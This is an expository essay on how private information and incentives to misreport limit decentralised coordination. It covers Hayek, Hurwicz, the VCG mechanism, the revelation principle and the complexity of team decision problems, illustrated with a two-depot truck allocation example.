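# Private information, misreporting and the limits of decentralised coordination

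## Why is it hard to coordinate when each agent knows something different?

The branches of a firm, the firms in a market and the programs in a computer network make decisions separately, and each usually holds a different part of the information needed for a good joint decision. Economists call such information private when one agent knows it and the others cannot observe it directly. Private information is hard to bring into joint decisions because learning local facts and passing them on takes time, effort and money, and because the people who hold the facts may gain by distorting them. Much of the theory comes from mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would bring it about.

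### Two depots and one truck

A delivery firm has two depots and one spare truck, which a dispatcher at head office must send to one of them. The truck's value to each depot depends on the day's orders, absences and breakdowns, and only that depot's manager can find it out. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and knowing one gives no clue to the other.

A dispatcher who knows neither depot's value can only choose by habit or a coin toss, and the truck then yields 50 on average. A dispatcher who knows both values sends the truck where it is worth more. The chance that both values fall below x is (x/100)², so the higher value averages two thirds of 100, or 66.7. Sending the truck to the depot with the higher value is the efficient decision, meaning the one that gives the greatest total value given all the information the group holds. It yields 16.7 more per morning,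 on average, than choosing without knowing the values.

The firm can collect that 16.7 only if someone first learns each value. A manager has nothing to report until she has gone through the morning's orders, and the time this takes away from loading vans is an acquisition cost.

The values must then reach the dispatcher. If only one depot's figure arrives, the dispatcher can compare it with 50, the average for the silent depot, and send the truck to whichever looks better. Half the time the truck goes to the silent depot and yields 50 on average. The other half it goes to the reporting depot, where the value averages 75, so the overall mean is 62.5. One honest figure recovers 12.5 of the 16.7 and the second adds only 4.2, which suggests that honest agents, too, may be right to settle for less than the full-information result.

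Finally, the figures must be true. A report is what an agent tells others about its private information, and nothing so far ensures that it is accurate. Suppose that each manager's bonus depends only on her own depot's profit, and that the dispatcher sends the truck to the depot with the higher report. If a manager's true value is 30 and her colleague is honest, reporting 30 gets her the truck three times in ten, for an expected profit of 9. Reporting 100 gets her the truck every time, for a profit of 30. She gains by exaggerating at every value between 0 and 100. If she reports 100 every morning while her colleague stays honest, the truck always goes to her depot and yields 50 on average, as if nobody had reported anything. If both managers report 100, the dispatcher has to choose at random, and the average is again 50. Misreporting means giving a report that differs from what the agent's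 own information supports. In both cases it eliminates the whole gain from communication, even though both managers know their values and both messages arrive.

The dispatcher's procedure is a simple mechanism, meaning a set of rules that turns agents' reports into a decision and, in some cases, payments. A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is each agent's best choice under it. Economists define "best" in a stricter and a looser way. Under the Nobel committee's stricter definition, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007), truth must be a dominant strategy, which is the best report whatever the other agents do. The looser definition, in Myerson's *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), requires only that honesty be best for an agent who expects the others to be honest. The dispatcher's rule fails under both. For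 other mechanisms the choice of definition matters a good deal, because a proof that no mechanism can do some job may hold under the stricter definition but fail under the looser one.

The problem is how the firm pays its managers. If both earn a share of the firm's total profit, a manager whose depot values the truck at 30 cuts her own bonus by taking it from a depot where it is worth 70. The managers then form a team, a group whose members have the same payoff but different information. Pratt and Zeckhauser write that members of a team have "an automatic incentive to co-operate", subject to limits on what information they can pass on and the resources this takes. These limits matter a great deal, since managers with a common goal still have to count the orders and get the figure to head office. The hope that many copies of one AI system would escape the problem rests largely on the idea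 that they are a team in this sense.

### Hayek and the dispute over planning

The argument that decision-makers can never gather all the relevant knowledge in one place became prominent through a political quarrel. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not allocate resources efficiently because, without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods would have no genuine market prices. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s and 1940s that a planning board could set prices and production targets. According to Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, they even claimed that such a board could improve on the market by correcting market failures.

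In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that nobody ever holds all the facts about wants, resources and techniques. They exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people. Hayek accepted that if somebody did hold them all, finding their best use would be a problem of pure logic, but an economist who starts from a complete list has assumed the difficulty away. In the case of the depots, any dispatcher can pick the larger of two numbers, but getting both numbers is hard.

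Hayek conceded that a board of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but not "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are knowing of a machine that stands partly idle, knowing of surplus stock that a firm could use if supplies were interrupted, and the knowledge of a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty.

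He gave two reasons why such knowledge is hard to collect. First, circumstances constantly change, and he thought economic problems arise only because of change. Second, a central authority receives its facts as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, often in the respects that matter for the decision. Head office may know correctly that the truck is worth 50 to each depot in an average month, but that doesn't help it decide where to send the truck this morning.

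The decision therefore seems to belong with the "man on the spot", though he also needs information from beyond his own surroundings. A depot manager with the keys to the truck, for example, cannot see the parcels piling up at the other depot. Hayek's answer was that prices supply the missing information. Suppose a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Users of tin need not know which has happened. They see that tin costs more, and they use less of it or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads through people who never learn its cause. Likewise, the depot managers do not need each other's order books if they have a single figure for what the truck is worth elsewhere.

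The original, verbal argument of Mises and Hayek had a gap, as Myerson (2009) points out in *Fundamental theory of institutions*. They relied heavily on the complexity of allocating resources, but if an economy is too complex to analyse, nobody can be sure that a market will find the efficient solution or that a planner will miss it. Later theorists filled part of the gap. Maskin describes results by Mount and Reiter (1974) and Jordan (1982) for an economy in which people only trade and no one's consumption affects anyone else. In a market, each trader reports one number per good (the amount she wants to buy or sell) and needs to see one number per good (its price). No other mechanism that always reaches a Pareto-optimal result, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, needs less information. Any other such mechanism that also leaves every trader at least as well off as before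 needs strictly more. Under those conditions, Hayek was right about how little market participants need to know. His further premise, that local knowledge cannot be transferred, is more open to challenge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI turns much of this knowledge into data that a centre can store and copy.

The essay contains much less about honesty. Hayek asked how to provide "inducements which will make the individuals do the desirable things", but that concerns what people do, and he did not discuss whether they would tell the truth about what they know. Maskin credits him with the claim that only the market is incentive compatible, citing his remark that nobody had yet designed an alternative in which individuals can choose their own pursuits. This reading is generous, because in context the remark is about a freedom that even the market's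 critics value.

### Hurwicz and the question of incentives

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, turned the quarrel into a subject in which claims can be proved. The debate with Lange and Lerner prompted his first work in the field, according to *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018). He separated the environment, meaning the agents with their resources, preferences and techniques, from the mechanism by which they reach an allocation. A theorist can then hold the environment fixed and compare a market with a planning board or an untried institution.

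In 1960 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to one another or to a "message center", and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) explains in *Popular information*. Hurwicz compared mechanisms by the quality of their outcomes and the amount of information they need. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *Optimality and informational efficiency in resource allocation processes*, reprinted his analysis of a "greed process", which has optimal equilibria in every environment without external effects. These include environments with indivisible goods, such as trucks, where the usual argument for perfect competition does not apply. But the process needs more information than the competitive market does.

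Hurwicz brought incentives into this analysis in a 1972 paper. Paul Samuelson had observed in 1954 that people who must pay for a public good, such as street lighting, in proportion to their benefit will understate the benefit. Hurwicz set out to formalise this and found, as Myerson recounts in the 2009 lecture, that the same problem affects ordinary private goods when competition is imperfect. When the number of traders is finite, each has some influence on the price, so a buyer can lower it by acting as though she wants less than she does. Nobody else can see her preferences, so nobody can tell this from honest trading. Hurwicz proved that with finitely many traders, no incentive-compatible mechanism can guarantee, for every combination of preferences in a broad class, a Pareto-efficient result that leaves each trader at least as well off as without trade. Postlewaite and Schmeidler note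 that the theorem uses the strict version of incentive compatibility, in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy, and that later work found much more was possible under looser versions.

The theorem applies to markets as well as to planning boards. Hayek's claim about information requires only that there be no external effects. For the matching claim about incentives, Maskin cites a proof by Hammond (1979) that also requires an economy so large that no trader can influence prices. A market with few traders can therefore work with little information and still give people a reason to misrepresent what they want.

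### Why one test does not settle the other

Myerson's Nobel lecture gives a small bargaining example in which it is easy for the traders to communicate what they know but hard to give them an incentive to do so honestly. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $20 or $100 to the only possible buyer. Each trader knows his or her own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's reported value is higher, recommends a sale at the midpoint of the two reports. If both traders answer honestly, these two short messages are enough for the sale to go ahead in exactly the three cases out of four in which both can gain.

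A seller to whom the object is worth nothing gains by lying. If he reports his true value, he sells at $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, for an average profit of $30. If he claims $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, for an average of $45. By the same arithmetic, a buyer who values the object at $100 gains by claiming $20. When both lie, the mediator receives the values $80 and $20 and recommends no sale, so the seller keeps an object that is worth nothing to him and $100 to the buyer.

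The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. A dispatcher who ignores all reports and tosses a coin gives the depot managers no reason to lie, and collects 50. A more instructive case is a family of mechanisms that Eric Maskin devised in 1977, whose equilibria all produce the outcome the designer wants. As Postlewaite and Schmeidler explain, each participant must announce the preferences of every agent in the economy, including her own. Her message gets longer as the number of agents grows, and a small mistake by one of them can lead to a very bad outcome for all. The incentives work, since no participant can gain by departing from the equilibrium alone, but the agents must already know one another's preferences, which is the knowledge that Hayek said was scattered.

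A payment scheme that stops people from lying can also discourage effort. In the 2009 lecture, Myerson considers a manager who privately knows whether an investment is likely to succeed. If the planner pays him a flat wage whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie. In a companion model, success depends on effort that the planner cannot see, so the manager will make the effort only if he has a stake in the result. But that stake again gives a manager who knows his project is poor a reason to report it as a good one. Similarly, a depot manager on a flat salary has no reason to exaggerate what the truck is worth to her, but she also lacks an incentive to go through the morning's orders to find out.

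## What limits coordination when everyone is honest?

Even if the depot managers and the dispatcher form a team, so that neither manager gains by exaggerating, the truck may go to the wrong depot. Finding out what the truck is worth to a depot takes time, communication with head office may be very limited, and three people acting separately need a plan to coordinate their actions.

### How many inquiries to make

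Suppose that going through the morning's orders at one depot takes staff time worth 5. Checking only the north depot raises the truck's average yield from 50 to 62.5, or 57.5 after subtracting the staff time. Checking both depots raises it to 66.7, but the staff time is then worth 10, which leaves 56.7. The team should therefore check only one depot. On one morning in four, the truck will then go to the depot where it is worth less, although nobody has lied or shirked. The decision is still efficient, since nobody in the group knows what the truck is worth to the south depot.

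This answer assumes that the team must fix the number of inquiries in advance. The team can do better if the north depot's figure arrives early enough for the dispatcher to decide whether to ask the south depot too. Asking is useful only if the reply might change where the truck goes. If the truck is worth 95 to the north depot, the south depot's value would have to exceed 95 to change the decision, and the expected gain from asking is about 0.1. If it is worth 50 to the north depot, the expected gain is 12.5. In general, the gain is x²/200 when the north depot's value x is below 50, and (100 − x)²/200 when it is above. The gain exceeds the cost of 5 when x is between about 32 and 68, which happens on 37% of mornings. If the dispatcher asks the south depot only on those mornings, the average after costs rises to 58.8. However, this takes longer, because the south depot cannot start counting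 until the north depot has finished.

In *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, Segal (2006) gives "evaluation costs", which agents incur in learning their own preferences, as one reason not to ask people for everything they could report. A team weighs these costs against the gain to the whole group, but a manager who paid for the inquiry out of her own bonus might make a different decision about whether to inquire.

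### One bit from each depot

Now suppose both managers already know their values, but each can send the dispatcher only one bit, "high" or "low". Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal (2011), in *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication*, worked out the best use of such messages when two or more bidders want one item. One of their motives was that an auction for routing a single packet over the internet needs short bids. Their best scheme for two bidders gives the highest average value that any one-bit scheme can reach, whether or not the bidders are self-interested, so it also applies to a team.

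In the obvious scheme, each manager says whether her value is above 50. The dispatcher sends the truck to the depot whose manager says "high", or tosses a coin if the messages are the same. This yields 62.5. The south depot's message adds nothing under this scheme, because the dispatcher could also get 62.5 from the north depot's message alone, by sending the truck north if it is "high" and south otherwise.

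In the best scheme, the managers use different cut-offs. The north manager says "high" if her value is above 33.3 (a third of the range), and the south manager says "high" if hers is above 66.7 (two thirds). If the messages are the same, the truck goes to the south depot.

| North depot | South depot | Chance | Truck goes to | Average value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 2/9 | south | 33.3 |
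| low | high | 1/9 | south | 83.3 |
| high | low | 4/9 | north | 66.7 |
| high | high | 2/9 | south | 83.3 |

The average over the four cases is 64.8, only 1.9 below the result with full information. Each cut-off works because it equals the other depot's average value in the case where the cut-off matters. When the south manager says "low", her depot's value averages 33.3, so the north depot should get the truck exactly when its own value is higher. When the north manager says "high", her depot's value averages 66.7, so the south depot should get the truck if its own value is higher. The team does better by giving the depots different cut-offs, even though the depots are identical. A shared cut-off at 50 divides the scale into only two ranges, and both depots fall into the same one half the time, whereas separate cut-offs divide the scale into three.

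Slightly longer messages remove most of the remaining loss. Blumrosen and colleagues show that this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of messages each bidder can choose from. With the same method of choosing cut-offs, the managers get 66.3 if they can send two bits each and 66.6 if they can send three.

The managers can also save bits by speaking in turn. Suppose the north manager tells the south manager whether her value is above 50. The south manager then keeps the truck if her own value is above 25 after hearing "low", or above 75 after hearing "high". This yields 65.6, again with two bits, one for the message and one for the decision. Segal gives an example in which taking turns loses nothing. Two agents each value an object at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Reporting both values takes four bits, but two are enough to give the object to someone who values it most in every case.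 One agent says whether his value is in the lower or the upper pair, and the other then names the winner. The gain from taking turns is limited, however. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that n bidders who all send their messages at once can match any exchange in turns if each message is n times as long.

Coarse messages may also reduce the effort of learning. A manager who only has to say whether the truck is worth more than 33.3 can stop counting orders as soon as the answer is clear.

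### Thirty items instead of one

Little communication is needed here only because there is a single truck to allocate. Suppose the depots have to divide 30 different items, including trucks, trailers, drivers and loading equipment. A trailer is useless without a truck, and a depot that already has one truck may have little use for another. To describe her needs, a manager would therefore have to value every combination of items, not just each item separately, and 30 items form 1,073,741,823 different combinations.

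*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) shows that a well-designed series of questions cannot always avoid this, even if the managers discuss only the bundles they have a real chance of getting. With two agents and unrestricted values, any procedure that is certain to find the best division must, in the worst case, communicate at least as many numbers as a complete list of one agent's values, which is 2^L − 1 numbers for L items. The theorem assumes that the agents are honest.

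The proof uses cases in which all divisions are tied. In each case, the south depot values every bundle at exactly what the north depot, if it held all 30 items, would lose by giving that bundle up. Every division then has the same total value, because whatever one depot gains from a transfer the other loses. Suppose the managers exchanged the same messages in two such cases, built on two different lists of the north depot's values, v and w. Each manager sees only her own list, so they would also exchange these messages if the north manager had list v and the south manager had the list that matches w, or the other way round. The procedure would therefore choose the same division in both of these mixed cases. In one of them, the total value of a division is a constant plus v minus w for the bundle that the north depot keeps. In the other, it is a constant plus w minus v. One division can be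 best in both only if v and w differ by the same amount for every bundle. An empty bundle is worth nothing on either list, so the lists would have to be identical. Every possible list therefore needs its own set of messages, and the messages must contain as much information as the list.

Communication can remain a heavy burden even if the firm settles for less than the best allocation. Giving all 30 items to the depot that values the whole lot more guarantees at least half the greatest possible value. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than half requires a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. For 30 items, their lower bound is about 155 million bits. These are worst cases, and a firm whose needs follow a simple pattern could manage with far fewer. The number of bits can also grow exponentially on average for some probability distributions of values, but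 Nisan and Segal do not claim that those distributions are realistic.

### What prices economise on

Mount and Reiter's 1974 theorem on how little information a market needs, and related work that Hurwicz published in 1977, made Hayek's case for prices precise. In Segal's restatement, confirming that an outcome is Pareto-optimal takes N(L − 1) numbers for N traders and L goods (leaving aside the trivial solution of giving everything to one person). Ten traders and five goods require 40 numbers, made up of four relative prices and 36 quantities. The remaining quantities follow from the traders' budgets and the total supply.

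A full description of the traders' preferences would take infinitely many numbers, because each trader would have to rank every possible combination of amounts of goods. With prices, she does not have to describe the combinations she will not choose. She only has to confirm that, at those prices, she can afford nothing better than the purchase proposed for her.

The count of 40 covers only checking an outcome that somebody has already proposed. Finding the right prices may take many rounds of adjustment, and Segal notes that nothing guarantees fast convergence in general. The theorem also requires that traders can divide every good as finely as they like and that their preferences are convex, meaning roughly that they like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two. A depot that needs either two whole trucks or none meets neither condition.

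Prices of some kind are unavoidable even outside these conditions. Nisan and Segal prove that any communication that finds an efficient allocation also reveals prices at which every agent is content with what she gets. For example, if the north depot reports a value below 33 for the single truck and the south depot reports a value above 67, anyone can work out that at a price of 50 the south depot would take the truck and the north depot would leave it. This holds for honest agents too, so prices are useful for more than giving people a reason to behave well. In the general case, though, each agent may need a separate price for every bundle, and with a billion bundles, listing the prices takes no less communication than listing the values.

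Whether prices reduce communication therefore depends on how the items relate to one another. The most favourable case is when the items are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one item never leads a buyer to give up another. Then 30 prices are enough for 30 items, and the agents can find them with a manageable amount of communication. Trucks and trailers are not gross substitutes, because a depot that gives up a truck when trucks become more expensive will also give up the trailer.

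Prices are not guaranteed to work under the weaker condition that an additional item is worth less to a depot the more it already has. Nisan and Segal show that, under this condition, finding the best division of 30 items between two depots can still require the managers to communicate some 155 million numbers. However, the managers can guarantee at least half the maximum value by going through the items one at a time and giving each to the depot that would gain more from it. This requires only one number per item from each manager.

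If all the items are identical, the agents must communicate as many numbers as there are items to find the best division. To get within any fixed percentage of the best, they need a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. When there are many items, honest agents can therefore communicate much less by accepting a small loss.

### A plan that nobody can improve alone

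The one-bit scheme for the truck works only if someone has worked out both cut-offs and the dispatcher's rule together and told all three people. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory for such problems, from the 1950s to their 1972 book. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a team problem as a shared objective, an information structure that specifies who observes what, and a policy for each decision-maker, which is a rule that prescribes an action for everything that person might observe.

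The theorist finds the set of policies with the highest expected payoff under each of two information structures. The difference between the two payoffs is the most that the team should spend to move from one structure to the other. In the depot example, an inquiry at the south depot raises the expected payoff by 4.2 but costs 5, so the team should not make it. The same method can be used to compare a divided team with a single decision-maker who has all the information. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this difference for pairs of language models and trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Marschak.

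One way to look for the best set of policies is to improve them one at a time, holding the others fixed, until no single change helps. Control theorists call the result person-by-person optimal, but it need not be the best plan. Suppose the dispatcher never reads the south depot's messages, so the south manager sends none, and the north manager uses a cut-off of 50. This plan yields 62.5, and nobody can improve it alone. The dispatcher has no messages from the south to read, the south manager has no reason to send messages that will be ignored, and 50 is the north manager's best cut-off given what the other two do. To reach 64.8, all three have to change together. In the same way, the team can remain at a yield of 50 if neither depot sends messages and the dispatcher always tosses a coin, even though all its members want the same thing and would tell the truth if asked.

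Radner showed in 1962 that this cannot happen under certain conditions. The payoff must vary smoothly with the members' actions and be strictly concave with a single peak, and nobody's action may affect what anyone else observes. The truck problem breaks both conditions, because the truck goes wholly to one depot or the other and because sending a message changes what the dispatcher sees. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts an important special case, in which the uncertain quantities are normally distributed and the costs are quadratic. Each member's best action can then be a linear function of what she observes. The paper also reports that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general problem NP-hard even when each member acts only once, so no fast method can solve it unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

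Yüksel (2016) finds that the set of available strategies is convex for a single, fully informed decision-maker, but not in a large class of team problems. One person with two workable plans can toss a coin and follow either, but team members who each toss their own coin may end up following different plans. Many standard optimisation methods rely on convexity, so they may not work for these team problems.

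### When an action is also a message

Linear policies are convenient, but they are not always best, even when the uncertainty is normal and the costs are quadratic. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a counterexample with only two decision-makers, each of whom acts once.

A railway yard can illustrate his problem. A wagon stands on a straight track, and its position is normally distributed around a marker with a standard deviation of 5 metres. A yardman sees exactly where the wagon is and may push it. A crane driver then gets a reading of the wagon's new position, which has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and has to place a hook as close to the wagon as possible. The team's penalty is 0.04 times the square of the distance pushed, plus the square of the distance by which the hook misses.

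If the yardman leaves the wagon alone, the crane driver does the best he can with the imperfect reading, and the average cost is 0.96. If the yardman always pushes the wagon to the marker, the hook never misses, but the pushing costs 1 on average. No linear policy, under which he pushes the wagon a fixed fraction of the way to the marker, costs less than 0.96. He can instead push it to one of two points, 5 metres left or right of the marker, whichever is nearer. The pushing then costs 0.40 on average. The two points are so far apart that the crane driver can almost always tell from his reading which one the wagon is at, so the hook's error practically disappears. The total cost of this nonlinear policy is less than half that of the best linear one.

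The yardman's push moves the wagon and also gives the crane driver information about where it is. The crane driver can use this information only if he knows the yardman's policy, so the two have to choose their policies together. Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of policies exists, but he did not find it. The problem becomes easy if the crane driver can see what the yardman saw, because the yardman then doesn't need to push and the hook lands on the wagon every time. The problem is hard because the yardman's action affects the crane driver's information, while the crane driver cannot see the facts on which the yardman acted. The same is true of many ordinary teams, in which people learn about each other's circumstances partly by watching what the others do.

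### Why the best plan is hard to compute

Most teams act more than once, which makes the number of possible plans enormous. Suppose two agents each receive one of two signals at every step and then choose one of two actions. Each agent's plan has to specify an action for every sequence of signals it might receive. With three steps, there are 14 such sequences and 16,384 plans for each agent, or about 268 million pairs of plans. With ten steps, the number of plans for each agent has 616 digits.

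A problem with many possible plans can still be easy if there is a short cut to the best one. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that no general short cut exists. In their model, a system moves through a finite set of states. At each step, every agent receives its own signal and chooses an action. Together, the actions determine the chances of the next state and a reward that the team shares. The problem is to decide whether some plan earns at least a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

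They found that with two or more agents, and a horizon shorter than the number of states, this question is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Some problems in NEXP provably have no algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Unlike NP-hardness, NEXP-completeness therefore rules out a fast general method without relying on any conjecture. If the classes EXP and NEXP differ, as most specialists believe, the worst-case running time grows faster than exponentially.

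The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a problem for a team. The puzzle is to decide whether a huge square board can be covered with tiles of certain types when only some types may lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues construct a game in which each agent sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it, without communicating with the other. They lose points if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, or if the squares are neighbours and the tiles do not fit. Since neither agent knows the other's square, they can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole board. Finding the best plan for the team is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle. A short description can specify a gigantic board, since a 30-digit side length fits on one line.

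Central control is much easier by this measure. If one controller sees the state of the system, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time. If one controller sees only imperfect signals, the problem belongs to PSPACE, a harder class that still lies within NEXP. That controller can condense everything it has seen into a set of probabilities for the possible states and choose its next action from those. An agent in a team must also allow for what its partners may have seen and how they will respond. Agents with separate signals face this harder problem even if their combined signals would reveal the state exactly. The proof assumes a planner who knows the rules of the system completely and draws up all the policies in advance, so choosing a good plan for separated agents can be intractable even when the planning is fully centralised.

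Communication can make planning easier as well as spread information. Bernstein and colleagues describe a tractable algorithm by Hsu and Marcus for agents who share what they know about the state at every step, even if the news arrives one step late. When agents share it only every K steps, the number of situations a similar method must consider grows doubly exponentially with K. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify classes of team problem that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P, and give polynomial-time algorithms for two useful classes in which agents work towards a goal. In every class they consider, letting the agents communicate leaves the worst-case difficulty unchanged. One plausible reason is that a planner has more to work out when it must decide which messages are worth sending, when to send them and what they should contain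 than when it can assume that everybody shares everything.

All these results concern exact solutions in the hardest cases, so they do not show that planning for an ordinary team of two depots is impractical. However, Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that even getting close to the optimum is just as hard in the worst case. The approximate methods that Bernstein and colleagues review, such as gradually adjusting the agents' policies to raise the reward, can at best guarantee a local optimum. A planner who uses them may stop at a plan that no small change would improve and miss a much better one that requires several agents to change what they do at once.

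## What does it cost to make truthful reporting pay?

A team can rely on short messages because its managers have no reason to distort them. If each manager cares only about her own depot and can exaggerate without penalty, both report 100, and the truck's average yield falls from 66.7 to 50. Head office can restore honesty by charging for the truck. But then somebody has to supply or absorb the money, and working out the right charge may take more communication than deciding which depot gets the truck.

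### Charging the winner the other depot's figure

Suppose the dispatcher still sends the truck to the depot with the higher report but now deducts the other manager's report from the winner's bonus. The loser pays nothing.

A manager values the truck at 30. If her colleague reports 20, an honest report gets her the truck for 20, a gain of 10. No other report would lower the price, because her colleague's report sets it, and a report below 20 would lose her the truck. If her colleague reports 45, she won't get the truck by reporting honestly. She could get it by reporting 50, but she would then pay 45 for something worth 30 to her. A false report changes the result only when the change hurts her. This holds whatever her colleague reports and for whatever reason, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

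With an honest colleague, she wins three times in ten and pays an average of 15 when she wins, so her expected profit is 4.5. If she always claimed 100, she would always win but pay 50 on average, losing an average of 20. Both managers therefore report honestly, and the truck again yields 66.7.

### The general rule

William Vickrey analysed this pricing rule for auctions in 1961. It works because the winner pays what the other depot loses by going without the truck. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to decisions of any kind. In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves considered a conglomerate whose head coordinates semi-autonomous subunits, and looked for pay rules under which the subunits' managers would report accurately, as members of a team do.

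In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each agent i reports a value vᵢ(x) for every possible decision x. The centre chooses the decision x* with the highest total reported value. Agent i then pays

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*)

The first term is the highest total value the other agents could get if agent i did not exist, and the second is the total value they get now. If the north depot wins the truck, it pays the value the south depot would have got from the truck in its absence. The south depot pays nothing, because the north depot would get the truck with or without it.

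Honesty is best for agent i. Her true value for x* minus her payment equals the total value of x* to everybody, minus a term that depends only on what the others report. She cannot influence that term, so she wants the decision that gives the greatest total value, counting her own value truthfully. The centre chooses that decision if her report is true.

This argument holds whatever form the term she cannot influence takes, so the designer can use that term to decide who ends up with the money. If the designer leaves it out, each agent receives the sum of the others' reported values. *The communication cost of selfishness* (Fadel and Segal, 2009) traces this version to earlier work and notes that others have named it the "Team Mechanism". In the depot case, the manager without the truck would receive an amount equal to the truck's value to the winner, so head office would pay out 66.7 on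 an average morning. Under the VCG rule, which gives the managers the same reason to be honest, head office collects 33.3 instead.

Groves and Loeb (1979), in *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, studied the same problem in divisions that depend on headquarters for pricing, funds and corporate research. Sharing the firm's profit among managers is simpler but gives a weaker guarantee of honesty. According to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, if managers do not mind effort, honesty is a dominant strategy under the Groves scheme but only a Nash equilibrium under profit sharing, where a manager can be sure that honesty is best only if her colleagues are honest too. If one manager overstates her needs, another who shares the profit may want to do the same to stop the truck from going to the wrong place.

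VCG guarantees only that an agent can't gain by lying alone. If the two managers agree that whoever needs the truck less will report 0, the other gets it free, and they can share the saving. The guarantee also requires that agents value money in the same units as the decision and that each knows her own value without anyone else's information.

### Why theorists can study honest mechanisms only

A designer could also let the managers haggle, bid in rounds or choose from a menu. The revelation principle makes it possible to prove that none of these would do better. For any equilibrium of any game the designer might set up, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism in which all agents just report their private information and the outcomes are the same.

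Suppose the winner pays her own bid rather than her colleague's. With values spread evenly between 0 and 100, each manager's best reply to the other is to bid half of what the truck is worth to her. The dispatcher could instead ask for true values, halve them and run the same auction with the halved figures. A manager who truthfully reports a value of 60 would then have a bid of 30 entered for her, which is the bid she would have chosen herself. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives the general argument that if an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, he could also have gained in the original game by acting as if his value were different, so he was not in equilibrium there. The Nobel Prize (2007) summary for general readers credits Allan Gibbard with the first version, in 1973, and says that several researchers independently extended it,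 including Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) and Myerson (1979).

The principle assumes that agents already know their private information and can report all of it. This is demanding for a manager who must value every combination of 30 items, or who has not yet gone through the morning's orders. Whether she goes through them at all depends in part on the payments. The designer must also be able to commit to using the reports only as announced. The principle is therefore more useful for proving what no mechanism can do than for designing one. Theorists have extended it to more complicated settings, and *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) proves a version for AI agents that can also act out of the designer's sight after reporting.

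### When no money can change hands

Many groups cannot use payments. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 separately proved a limit on rules that use only agents' reported rankings to choose one outcome. If at least three outcomes are possible under such a rule, and each agent may have any ranking of them, honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone only if the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed agent always gets her favourite of those outcomes.

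Voting can reward misreporting. Three managers each cast one vote for a day to close a shared yard, and Monday wins if there is a three-way tie between Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The north manager wants Monday. The south manager prefers Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Monday, and the west manager prefers Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Monday. If everyone votes honestly, the votes tie and Monday wins. If the west manager votes for Tuesday instead, Tuesday wins and she avoids her worst result. A different voting rule could remove this incentive, but by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every non-dictatorial rule under which any of the three days can win gives some voter a reason to misreport in some situation.

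The theorem depends on all its conditions. With only two outcomes, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The theorem also doesn't apply when managers can make payments, because payments rule out some rankings of the outcomes. For any given use of the truck, every manager would rather pay less than more.

With one truck and two depots there are only two outcomes, so the theorem does not apply, but the lack of payments is just as damaging. Each manager always wants the truck and will report whatever gives her the best chance of getting it. She has no reason to lie only when her report does not affect that chance. She is then no more likely to get the truck on a morning when she badly needs it, so the average yield cannot exceed 50, and truthful reporting without payments gains the firm nothing on any single morning.

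### Who makes up the difference?

VCG payments rarely add up to the amount the group needs. Suppose two divisions could share a warehouse that costs 100. One values it at 70 and the other at 60, so building it creates a net gain of 30. Under the VCG rule, each division pays the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover. The first pays 100 − 60 = 40 and the second pays 100 − 70 = 30. Head office collects 70 and has to cover the remaining 30.

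The shortfall equals the warehouse's net gain because a division will report truthfully only if the payments let it keep everything that the project adds for the group. Each of the two divisions therefore gains 30, or 60 in total, but the warehouse creates only 30.

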